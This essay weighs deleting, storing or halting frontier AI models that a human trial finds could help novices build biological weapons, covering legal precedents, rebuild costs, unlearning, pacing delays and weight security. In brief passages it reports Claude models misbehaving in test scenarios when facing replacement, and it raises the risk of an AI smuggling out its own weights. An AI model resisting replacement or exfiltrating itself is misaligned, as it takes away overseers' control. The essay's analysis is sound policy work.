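Nobody appears to have proposed deletion for exactly this case, in which a slow human trial shows that a finished model is too dangerous. The nearest argument is in *On model weight preservation*, an essay the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote after Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its old models. He imagines that a Claude model has been on sale for some time when somebody discovers that it is extremely good at, for example, building biological weapons. Anthropic would then need to be able to shut it down at once, and he suggests equipping its data centres with sprinklers filled with petrol. If the danger were severe enough, he thinks, keeping the weights might be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out. He considers this scenario plausible enough that Anthropic should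 not have made the promise.

Other writers list deletion as an option but don't argue for it at length. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a guide to handling incidents with models already in use, includes "decommissioning", which covers erasing data and physically destroying equipment. This option comes near the end of a long list that begins with blocking individual users, and according to a footnote, there are few resources on how to decommission an AI model. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to delete weights only if it could not secure them. MIRI's summary of its draft treaty includes the supervised destruction of chips but no duty to delete trained models.

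Barnett, who works at MIRI and wants governments to be able to stop dangerous training, writes that deleting a catastrophically dangerous model "would not resolve the problem", mainly because other countries might be unable to confirm that every copy was gone. This is an objection to relying on deletion in a treaty. It should matter less to a government that has full access to a company on its own territory and mostly fears theft.

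### What the developer would have to destroy

Deleting only the final weights would leave many other copies. Barnett points out that developers ordinarily train a model by running many instances of the weights on different chips, and that they save numerous checkpoints as they go. A checkpoint from the last weeks of training may be almost as capable as the finished model. A snapshot similar enough to the finished model to stand in for it in a human trial, as one did for Mythos Preview, also needs deleting.

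Backups are harder to find because they may be kept in another building or with another company to survive accidents. The files are also easy to move. Barnett puts the size of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Developers also make altered versions of a model. They fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose, and compress it so that it costs less to run. Each altered version can keep most of the original's knowledge. Cloud companies that serve the model to customers may hold their own copies, as may government testers and research partners. A deletion order that applied only to the developer's own disks would miss the copies held by others.

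Models that learned from the dangerous one are the hardest copies to define. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an older model's outputs to give it many of the same abilities. An essay on software progress from the research institute Epoch AI gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took about 3% of the computation. A distilled model contains none of the original files but might still have the skill that worried people.

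A deletion rule that covered every model trained on any text from the dangerous one might cover most of the industry's models, because people post chatbot answers online and other developers collect them. A more workable rule would require the developer to list every model it had deliberately trained on the dangerous model's outputs, test each one for the same dangerous ability, and delete those that had it.

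### Orders to delete models in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has been ordering companies to delete models since 2019. The first order, quoted in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete the personal data it had collected and any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from them. The reasoning was that a company should not keep profiting from a model it had built with data it had no right to.

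The case of Everalbum, a photo app, gave more detail on how deletion should happen. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after promising to delete them. A settlement finalised in 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. It had 90 days to delete the models, according to the law firm Mintz (2024), and in January 2022 it reported that it had done so.

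Later settlements also required companies to delete models. The 2022 settlement over Kurbo, which had collected children's data, covered models even though algorithms were not the real issue in the case, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) observes. Another law firm, Lathrop GPM, describes similar settlements with the camera company Ring and the education platform Edmodo.

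These cases show that an American regulator can get a company to destroy a model and that lawyers can write an order broad enough to cover its derivatives. They are a weaker precedent for deleting a dangerous model, because the orders were based on how the companies had obtained their data, not on what the models could do. If a developer trained a model on lawful data and a trial later showed that the model helped novices build viruses, a government would probably need a different legal power to order its deletion.

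A recent case also shows how late deletion can come. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photos in April 2026, after the FTC settled with OkCupid, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai did not say how long the models had been in use, and that nobody knows whether they survive elsewhere through licences or derived models. People whose photos were in the collection might still welcome the deletion, but when a model poses a weapons risk, twelve years is far too long to wait, and one surviving copy may be enough to cause the harm.

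### How long deletion buys

Even if every copy of the weights is deleted, the developer still has the training data, the code and staff who have trained the model once and know which approaches failed. Its competitors still have their own models. Deletion therefore only delays the arrival of a comparable model, and its value depends mostly on how long the delay is.

Suppose the original training run cost $500 million. If the cost of reaching the same capability falls threefold a year, repeating the run would cost about $167 million after one year and $56 million after two. Scher and colleagues use threefold as the historical rate at which the required computation falls, but that now looks low. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of about tenfold a year once all stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, repeating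 the run would cost $5 million after two years.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a higher figure by tracking the least computation any model had needed to reach a given score. At that rate, the computation needed halves every two months. The estimate depends partly on subjective weights for different levels of capability, so it is better read as an upper scenario than a forecast.

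Chips are also getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. The last column of the table adds this effect, assuming that the trend continues and benefits whoever is doing the training.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | After two years, with cheaper chips |
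|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $250 million | $125 million | $56 million |
| 3-fold | $167 million | $56 million | $25 million |
| 10-fold | $50 million | $5 million | $2.3 million |
| 50-fold | $10 million | $200,000 | $90,000 |
| 60-fold | $8 million | $140,000 | $63,000 |

By the best guess, the cost of repeating the training run would fall to about that of the Active Site trial ($1.9 million) in a little over two years. But the range is so wide that a government can't tell from the table whether deletion would keep the model out of a small group's reach for two years or for five. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design, which today's language models use, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself.

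A small group may have a harder time than these figures imply. The table counts only the final run and leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of data. Epoch AI also describes evidence that some improvements save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones, so a group with a small budget would gain less from them. On the other hand, the author thinks that most of the progress may come from better data rather than cleverer algorithms. If so, the training data are among the most valuable things left after a deletion, and a developer that deletes a dangerous model but leaves the data unprotected makes it easier for a thief to build another.

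All of this assumes that a would-be poisoner has to repeat the work, but they could wait for another company to publish a model that is just as good. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones in general capability, according to Epoch AI. The actual lag may be longer. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* notes that Epoch AI uses a generous definition of catching up, and that developers of closed models keep some of their most capable ones unreleased. In computer security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months, while Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months.

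None of these figures measures biological ability, where the lag could be longer, for instance because a company that publishes weights might leave the most dangerous material out of its training data. But at Active Site's pace, a trial of GPT-6.2 Astra would produce results seven months after the model's release. If the average lag held, an open-weight model of about the same general ability would by then have been online for three months, and deleting the developer's own copy would make the public hardly any safer.

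The same point applies to the risk of theft. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge the release of open weights by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what already exists. By that standard, a stolen copy matters only while the thief can't get equivalent help elsewhere. With the invented 2% yearly chance of theft, deletion removes an 18% risk if the model stays unmatched for ten years, but only about 0.7% if somebody publishes an equal after four months. Deletion is therefore most valuable when the model is far ahead of others in biology, or when governments have also stopped everyone else from building its equal. Otherwise, deletion sacrifices a lot to reduce the risk for only a few months.

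### If the trial was wrong

The most natural worry about deletion is that nobody can undo it, and trials can give wrong results. If regulators used a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, they would on average condemn one in every 20 harmless models they tested. When a trial has as few successes as Active Site saw, a handful of participants can also change the result.

But the costs in the table apply to the owner too. A developer that deleted a $500 million model by mistake would still have its data, code and staff, and by Epoch AI's best guess, a year later it could train an equally capable model for about $50 million. The new model would not be identical, and the company would have lost a year's revenue from the old one, so the loss from a false alarm would be large but limited. The cheaper the model is to rebuild, the smaller that loss becomes, but cheaper rebuilding also makes a justified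 deletion less effective.

Deleting the weights would also prevent scientists from repeating the trial with more participants or testing whether better filters would have been enough. They could still check the trial in ways that don't require the model. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, reanalyzed the Active Site trial from chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. A regulator could require the developer to keep such records when it deletes the weights, although some of the transcripts might contain dangerous instructions.

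A second trial before deletion would guard against false alarms, but it would mean keeping the weights for at least another eight weeks. That seems acceptable for a model already withdrawn from sale and stored offline. If the developer could not protect the weights for that long, the case for deleting them at once would be much stronger.

Defensive research is harder to give up. A government might want its scientists to use the model to work on vaccines, and to study how the model gives dangerous help so that they can recognise the same ability in the next one. Researchers lose little by waiting if an equally skilled model will be available in a few months. They lose a lot if the model is unique, but that is also when a theft would do the most harm.

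### Promises to keep old models

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, has promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public or used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). The promise makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous, and it does not cover what would happen to the weights if the company closed. Until Anthropic rewrote its safety policy three months later, it had also promised to delete a model in an extreme case.

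Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, the first of its models to go through the full process under these commitments, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The process includes interviewing the model about its retirement and recording any preferences it expresses.

Anthropic gives several reasons for its policy of preserving model weights. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and Anthropic hopes preservation will make retirement seem less threatening to them. The last reason, which Anthropic considers the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

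These reasons justify keeping most models, since storage is cheap. But for a model that could help a novice cause an epidemic, the first two look weak, because researchers' comparisons and users' affection can't justify a serious risk to thousands of strangers.

Häggström rejects the argument from misbehaviour outright. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy because an AI system might do something dangerous when annoyed, they should never have built or released that system. This is a good argument about what developers should have done earlier, but it is less helpful to someone who already has such a model. Later models might be more likely to resist if they learned that a company had deleted an earlier one, and nobody knows how large that effect would be.

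He takes the welfare argument more seriously, as a matter of precaution. A stored model is not running, however, so if it has experiences at all, it presumably has none in storage, and deletion would cause no pain that storage avoids. The model would lose the possibility of being run again. How much that matters depends on whether it has an interest in continuing to exist, which is disputed even for some animals. The essay *Model weight preservation* concludes that Anthropic's promise sets a good precedent but that the case for preservation as a direct benefit to models is weaker than it first seems.

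Even if deletion wrongs a model, preservation would give a dangerous model little more than a theoretical chance of revival, because a developer that must keep it secure will probably never run it again. Future models would therefore lose almost nothing if Anthropic made a narrow exception to its promise for models that a confirmed trial had shown to be catastrophically dangerous, and it could keep the policy for the rest.

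### The smallpox stocks

Governments have argued for decades over a similar decision, whether to destroy the last stocks of the smallpox virus. In 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham caught smallpox in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory and died, which showed the danger of keeping the virus. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Dozens of laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, and by the mid-1980s only two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

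A deadline for destroying those two passed at the end of 1993, and so did later ones. In 1999 the World Health Assembly, in which the organisation's member states vote, agreed to keep the virus temporarily for research, and it then kept postponing a final date. Supporters of destruction argued that an accident or theft could bring back a disease that had killed hundreds of millions. Opponents replied that scientists needed live virus to develop drugs, vaccines and tests, and that hidden samples might exist in other countries.

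Both sides could point to later events. In 2014 staff clearing out a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and the virus in two of them was still alive. If a careful government can lose track of vials for half a century, a company can lose track of a checkpoint. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported rebuilding horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. Destroying the last samples could therefore no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone, just as deleting one model's weights can't guarantee that nobody will train a similar model.

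The reduction from dozens of collections to two is the more successful part of the story. A developer could similarly delete the copies held by cloud companies, partners and its own offices, and keep just one offline in a guarded building. A reader who replied to Häggström's essay suggested a similar plan, in which safety researchers would study the model for a time in an isolated facility before it was permanently deleted on a fixed date.

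Keeping the weights in storage until a fixed deletion date is probably the best compromise, if the storage is secure. It would allow a second trial and some defensive research while removing most of the places where a thief could steal a copy. Its main weakness is that the date could be postponed. Each time the deadline for destroying the smallpox virus approached, somebody had a reasonable case for one more research project, and a model worth billions of dollars would attract many more such cases than a virus with no commercial use. The deadline would be more credible if deletion went ahead automatically unless an outside body voted to stop it.

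### Removing only the dangerous knowledge

A less drastic idea, called machine unlearning, is to erase what the model knows about weapons and keep the rest. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes several ways to attempt this. Researchers can look for the numbers in the network that hold the unwanted knowledge and alter or remove them, or they can study which parts of the network become active when the subject comes up. They then test whether the knowledge is gone by asking the model questions that they did not use during the unlearning.

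*Deployment Corrections* notes that the usual training with human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without directly removing its ability to give them. Unlearning is meant to remove that ability, but so far it does not do so reliably. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which further training restored capabilities that researchers had supposedly removed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still describes unlearning and similar safeguards as early-stage and technically demanding.

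This weakness may be tolerable for a model on the developer's own servers, because ordinary customers can't retrain the weights as they please. Unlearning can add a useful layer beneath the filters there. But a thief can retrain the weights, as can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Theft is the main danger that deletion is meant to prevent, so unlearning is least dependable where a government would most want it as a substitute. The developer would also have to destroy the original weights, or the thief could take those instead.

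Even if unlearning worked perfectly, developers would still have to decide what to remove. A list of known poisons is fairly easy to separate from the rest of biology, but it is harder to separate the skill with viral shells that makes Anthropic's models promising for gene therapy.

Some researchers hope that leaving dangerous material out of the training data will work better than trying to remove the knowledge afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) discusses this approach as a way to make open-weight models more resistant to harmful retraining. But filtering the data can't fix a model that has already learned the material. The developer would have to train a new model from scratch on the filtered data and still decide what to do with the old one.

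## The case that only an earlier halt prevents the danger

People who favour an early halt would rather a dangerous model were never created. A developer that stops before training one has no weights to delete, store or put behind filters. Anyone who relies on a later response takes on a task that may last for years and allows no mistakes.

MIRI makes this argument most fully. In the long version of its draft treaty, Scher and colleagues argue that governments can't wait and pause later. Nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop a dangerous ability, they argue, so governments should set limits low enough that no developer passes the danger point by accident. Passing it is hard to undo. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe if run, governments have to control running models as well as training them. The draft treaty mainly controls training, and Scher and colleagues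 expect that controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

Inspectors have a much better chance of finding the tens of thousands of chips that training takes than the few that a stolen copy needs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard monitoring every running copy of a deployed model as difficult but critical to many of the goals a treaty might have. Halting before the model is trained avoids this problem because there are no copies to monitor.

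The draft treaty sets cautious limits on training. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow for a training run, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Both models were public in 2025. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues accept that this would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that it would hurt the industry and financial markets.

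They accept those drawbacks because their main fear is superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, which they think could wipe out humanity. They count new biological weapons among the dangers that humanity would probably survive, so their argument is weaker when the only worry is a model that helps people make weapons. It still partly applies, because they also name biological weapons as a possible case in which attacking takes few resources and defending is infeasibly hard. If they are right about that, a government can't count on adapting after a dangerous model has appeared.

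Westover (2026) makes a similar argument in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He compares a plan to block only dangerous deployments to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may be weaker than expected. He also points out that a developer close to building a dangerous model already has a recipe worth stealing, so the danger begins before the weights exist. By that reasoning, even a halt in the last weeks of training may come too late.

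An untrained model still needs some containment, because somebody has to keep everyone from training it, and that gets harder as training methods improve. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 such chips today. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, the same run would fit on 16 chips in about eight years, and at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, in under four. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training for this reason. An early halt therefore replaces guarding one model with policing chips and research, which is arguably easier at first but gets harder over time.

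### A simple comparison

Four quantities make the choice easier to think about. Suppose a developer is partway through training a model when benchmarks and red-teaming suggest that it may be dangerous.

- q is the chance, on that proxy evidence, that the model is dangerous.
- r is the added chance that late responses fail, compared with never finishing the model.
- L is the average loss if they do fail.
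- C is the cost of halting, including lost revenue, delayed medicines and any ground lost to competitors.

An early halt is worthwhile when q × r × L is greater than C. The developer incurs C whether or not the model is dangerous, but avoids the loss L only if the model is dangerous and the late responses would have failed.

A small monthly chance of failure adds up to a large one over time. If the filters, locks and internal rules together have a 1% chance of failing in any month, the chance that they fail at least once in 24 months is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%.

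Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion and one failure in 200 would lead to one. The average loss per failure, L, is then $50 billion. If q is 10%, halting avoids an expected loss of about $1.07 billion, which is only slightly more than the cost of halting if that cost is $1 billion. These figures are illustrative, and the table shows how the result changes when one of them changes.

| Case | q | r | L | q × r × L | Worth $1 billion? |
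|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10% | 21% | $50 billion | $1.07 billion | Barely |
| Weaker proxy evidence | 2% | 21% | $50 billion | $0.21 billion | No |
| Stronger proxy evidence | 50% | 21% | $50 billion | $5.4 billion | Yes |
| Late responses fail 0.1% of the time each month | 10% | 2.4% | $50 billion | $0.12 billion | No |
| Late responses fail 5% of the time each month | 10% | 71% | $50 billion | $3.5 billion | Yes |
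| A competitor publishes an equal model after four months | 10% | 3.9% | $50 billion | $0.20 billion | No |
| One failure in 2,000 leads to a pandemic | 10% | 21% | $5 billion | $0.11 billion | No |
| One failure in 20 leads to a pandemic | 10% | 21% | $500 billion | $10.7 billion | Yes |

Because the formula multiplies the inputs, a tenfold error in any of them has the same effect, but people are likely to be more wrong about some inputs than others. Starting from 10%, q can rise at most tenfold. Reasonable people could disagree a hundredfold about how often a failure would lead to a pandemic, and nearly as much about how often late responses fail. A human uplift trial mostly helps estimate q, so two governments could accept the same trial result and still disagree about whether to halt if only one of them trusts its developers' security.

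The formula also explains why MIRI is much more willing to halt than most people. If L includes human extinction, almost any q and r will justify almost any C. Someone who worries only about weapons has to calculate whether a halt is justified.

The row with the competitor's model matters most because a halt, like deletion, helps only until somebody else has an equally dangerous model. So r should cover only the months before then. If that takes four months rather than 24, more than 80% of the benefit is lost.

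### Acting before the proof arrives

Developers already act on proxy evidence, though so far mostly by adding safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its ASL-3 protections for the first time, although it had not shown that the model gave dangerous help. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the step as a precaution, taken because the model had done well enough in tests that the company could no longer confidently rule out significant help to people with a basic scientific education.

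The evidence at the time was mixed. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below leading experts on a test of practical virology to scoring well above them. In written trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. But in a small laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight participants, Anthropic saw no sign that an earlier Claude model helped. All the participants did surprisingly well, even those without AI. Anthropic took this as a hint that lacking hands-on skill might hinder novices less than many experts believed, which made the written results a little more worrying.

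Acting on such evidence made sense because the precaution was cheap. If the stronger protections cost $20 million and halved r, they would be worth their cost at any q above about 0.4%, given the other starting figures. A $1 billion halt is worth its cost only if q is above 9%. The developer could also loosen the protections later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filters. Opus 4 is therefore a good precedent for acting before there is proof, but a weak one for halting, because Anthropic finished the model and sold it.

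A year later, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, its higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It believed that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to do harm. In September it concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold either, because the model could not replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

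Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably fell short of CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The decision depended heavily on the opinions of a few people, possibly fewer than ten, and only three experts had judged how much the model could help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an independent group to check its conclusion about chemical and biological weapons, although it had done so for other risks.

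Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic put it below CB-2 as well. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which some participants worked on a problem involving phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 people on that problem said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored higher than three out of ten for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new or important.

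Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. He expects some future model to make a sudden advance and doubts that this method of testing will catch it beforehand. This is, in brief, the argument for halting earlier. Anthropic made each of these judgements when the model was finished or nearly finished, and the uncertainty did not stop it from building the next one. If one of the three models did cross the threshold, nobody noticed in time to halt its training.

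The same record also supports the other side. Anthropic and its critics agreed that the models were probably below the threshold, so a government that halted training at that point would have stopped a valuable model that was probably not dangerous enough to qualify. The formula could still justify halting, because "probably below" is compatible with a q of 10% or 20%. But the decision would be very hard to defend in parliament, especially when q comes from the impressions of a few experts.

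### False alarms

The best reason to distrust proxy evidence is that it has already misled people. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A halt rule based on that test might have stopped training at that point. A few months later, novices with AI did no better than those without it at the core tasks of the Active Site trial. Luca Righetti writes in his essay for METR that this result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions.

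The trial should not have reassured them very much, though. Suppose that before the trial, a forecaster thought there was a 10% chance that AI doubled a novice's odds of success and a 90% chance that it had no effect. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so it would miss one 64% of the time. If AI had no effect, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would find nothing 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a doubling after a result that finds nothing is

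0.10 × 0.64 ÷ (0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 7%.

The real result was slightly unfavorable to AI, so the forecaster's estimate should be somewhat lower than that. If a doubling counts as dangerous, using 7% as q in the earlier example cuts the benefit of halting to about $750 million, and the halt no longer pays. If L were twice as large, it would still pay. The best trial so far could therefore have changed the decision only if the decision was already close.

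Righetti gives other reasons for caution. A trial measures what participants manage to get out of a model. The models could have looked at photographs of the participants' experiments, but 40% of participants never uploaded an image. Other companies may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He still thinks the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone.

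The more serious reply is that later models may be more dangerous. If a government had halted all training in early 2025, it would have been wrong about the danger of that year's models, as far as anyone can tell. But it would also have prevented Mythos 5, which its developer says could significantly help a well-resourced group do harm. Whether the halt would have been a mistake depends on how long it lasted and what the world gained from the models in between. Those gains are large, and many of them are in medicine and software security.

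A short halt would reduce this problem. If the developer pauses training for the eight weeks of laboratory work, participants test the latest version rather than an out-of-date snapshot, and training can resume if the result is reassuring. The developer would then face a couple of months' delay rather than the loss of the model. It would have to guard the half-trained weights during the halt, and the trial would have to be ready to start the day training stops.

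### Halting the next model instead

Some of the disagreement disappears if a finding that comes too late for one model can trigger a halt on the next. The government would then be acting on a human trial instead of a benchmark score, which answers much of the complaint about false alarms. A more capable successor to a dangerous model is very probably dangerous too, so q might be 90%. With the other starting figures, halting the successor would avoid an expected loss of $9.6 billion.

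MIRI's draft treaty provides for most of this. According to MIRI's summary, the treaty's technical body could test new models to revise the limits on training. Its director-general could change key limits in an emergency for up to 30 days without approval from the council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. For training runs large enough to need monitoring, the technical body could ask for data on the model at particular checkpoints and pause the run if it found something alarming. A bad result for a model in one country could therefore stop training in another. The training pause in Anthropic's 2025 policy was a narrower version of the same idea.

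But developers don't wait for the results before starting the next model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. If an eight-week trial of Mythos 5 had begun on launch day, the laboratory work would have ended in early August, about four weeks before the release of Mythos 5.1, when most of that model's training was presumably complete. If the results had taken as long to appear as Active Site's did, they would have come out in February 2027, after the release of Mythos 5.2 as well. So a rule meant to stop the next model may only stop the second or third model after the one tested, and the government would need late responses for all the earlier ones.

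Regulators could shorten this delay by requiring developers to report results as soon as the laboratory work ends, or by forbidding them to start a new training run until a trial of the last model has finished. The second rule would be expensive, but it would ensure that the evidence arrives before the next training run begins. A government would also have to decide who runs the trials, because a company has an incentive to choose an easy trial, or avoid one altogether, if a bad result would halt its next model.

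None of this would satisfy someone who shares MIRI's main fear, because a single superintelligent model could be the last one humans build. Halting the next model is more reasonable when the danger is biological weapons, because a model that gives novices moderate help adds to the risk each month without making a disaster certain, and stopping a much more capable successor may prevent most of the harm.

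### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, postponed the pretraining of its next model from that month to January, according to Amodei's announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of the new model's weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

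This delay is close to an early halt, because Anthropic acted before the model existed and without proof that it would be dangerous. It also shows that a company can arrange security before training. But no finding about biology triggered the delay, and the company planned from the start to train the model.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The postponement is much shorter than six weeks mainly because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better methods during the delay, and the company can use those methods when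 training starts.

The same model gives larger effects for a waiting period before a company uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait of this kind. Lifland estimates that keeping it up would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In the same estimate, a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence and got 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 for a 60-day one. The delays would be this short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

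These estimates concern the automation of research and office work, so they don't directly measure biological danger. If the postponed model turns out to be good at helping novices build viruses, the delay keeps it from the public for up to six weeks. At a 1% monthly failure rate, that removes a risk of about 1.4%, compared with 21% for withholding it for two years. With the other starting figures, the delay is worth about $70 million. It has this benefit only if no competitor releases an equal model in those weeks.

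A company that halts alone can't stop its competitors from catching up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up. A single American company would have less time, because its American competitors are closer. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by employees of the leading AI companies, describes the intense pressure this puts on each company and country not to slow down alone. In July 2026 the statement, which had 1,386 signatures, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down together.

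Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a voluntary halt is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and needed its chips for the next stage anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee and could presumably check whether a pause is real. A competitor deciding whether to slow down too would want their confirmation. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed temporary slowdowns in September but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

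People who study the problem disagree about whether halting alone is worthwhile. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks stopping AI progress and later resuming it from a worse position would be a blunder, though he is more open to slowing down. Amodei rejects a general pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal, and would resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

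Westover gives the best argument for halting when a company has to go first. A promise to stop once models become dangerous is hard to believe, and by then there may be too little time to negotiate. A company that accepts a real loss now gives competitors and foreign governments some reason to think it would do so again. That may be worth more than the two or three days, but only if others halt too.

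## Whether stored weights can be protected from theft

A developer can safely keep a dangerous model only if it can prevent theft of the weights. A thief can remove the safeguards and run the copy outside the developer's control.

People who would keep a dangerous model generally trust the security protecting its stored weights, while people who would delete it or halt earlier generally don't. Theft accounts for most of the remaining risk once a developer has withdrawn a model and its staff have stopped running it, so people who agree on what a human trial found can still disagree about whether to keep the model. In the earlier comparison, the losses from halting far outweighed the benefits if late responses had a monthly failure rate of 0.1%, but halting was clearly worthwhile if the rate was 5%.

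### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Later work has widely adopted these levels. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
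|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Two-step login, standard commercial security tools |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
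| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed widely at the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a capable state that had made the theft a priority. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

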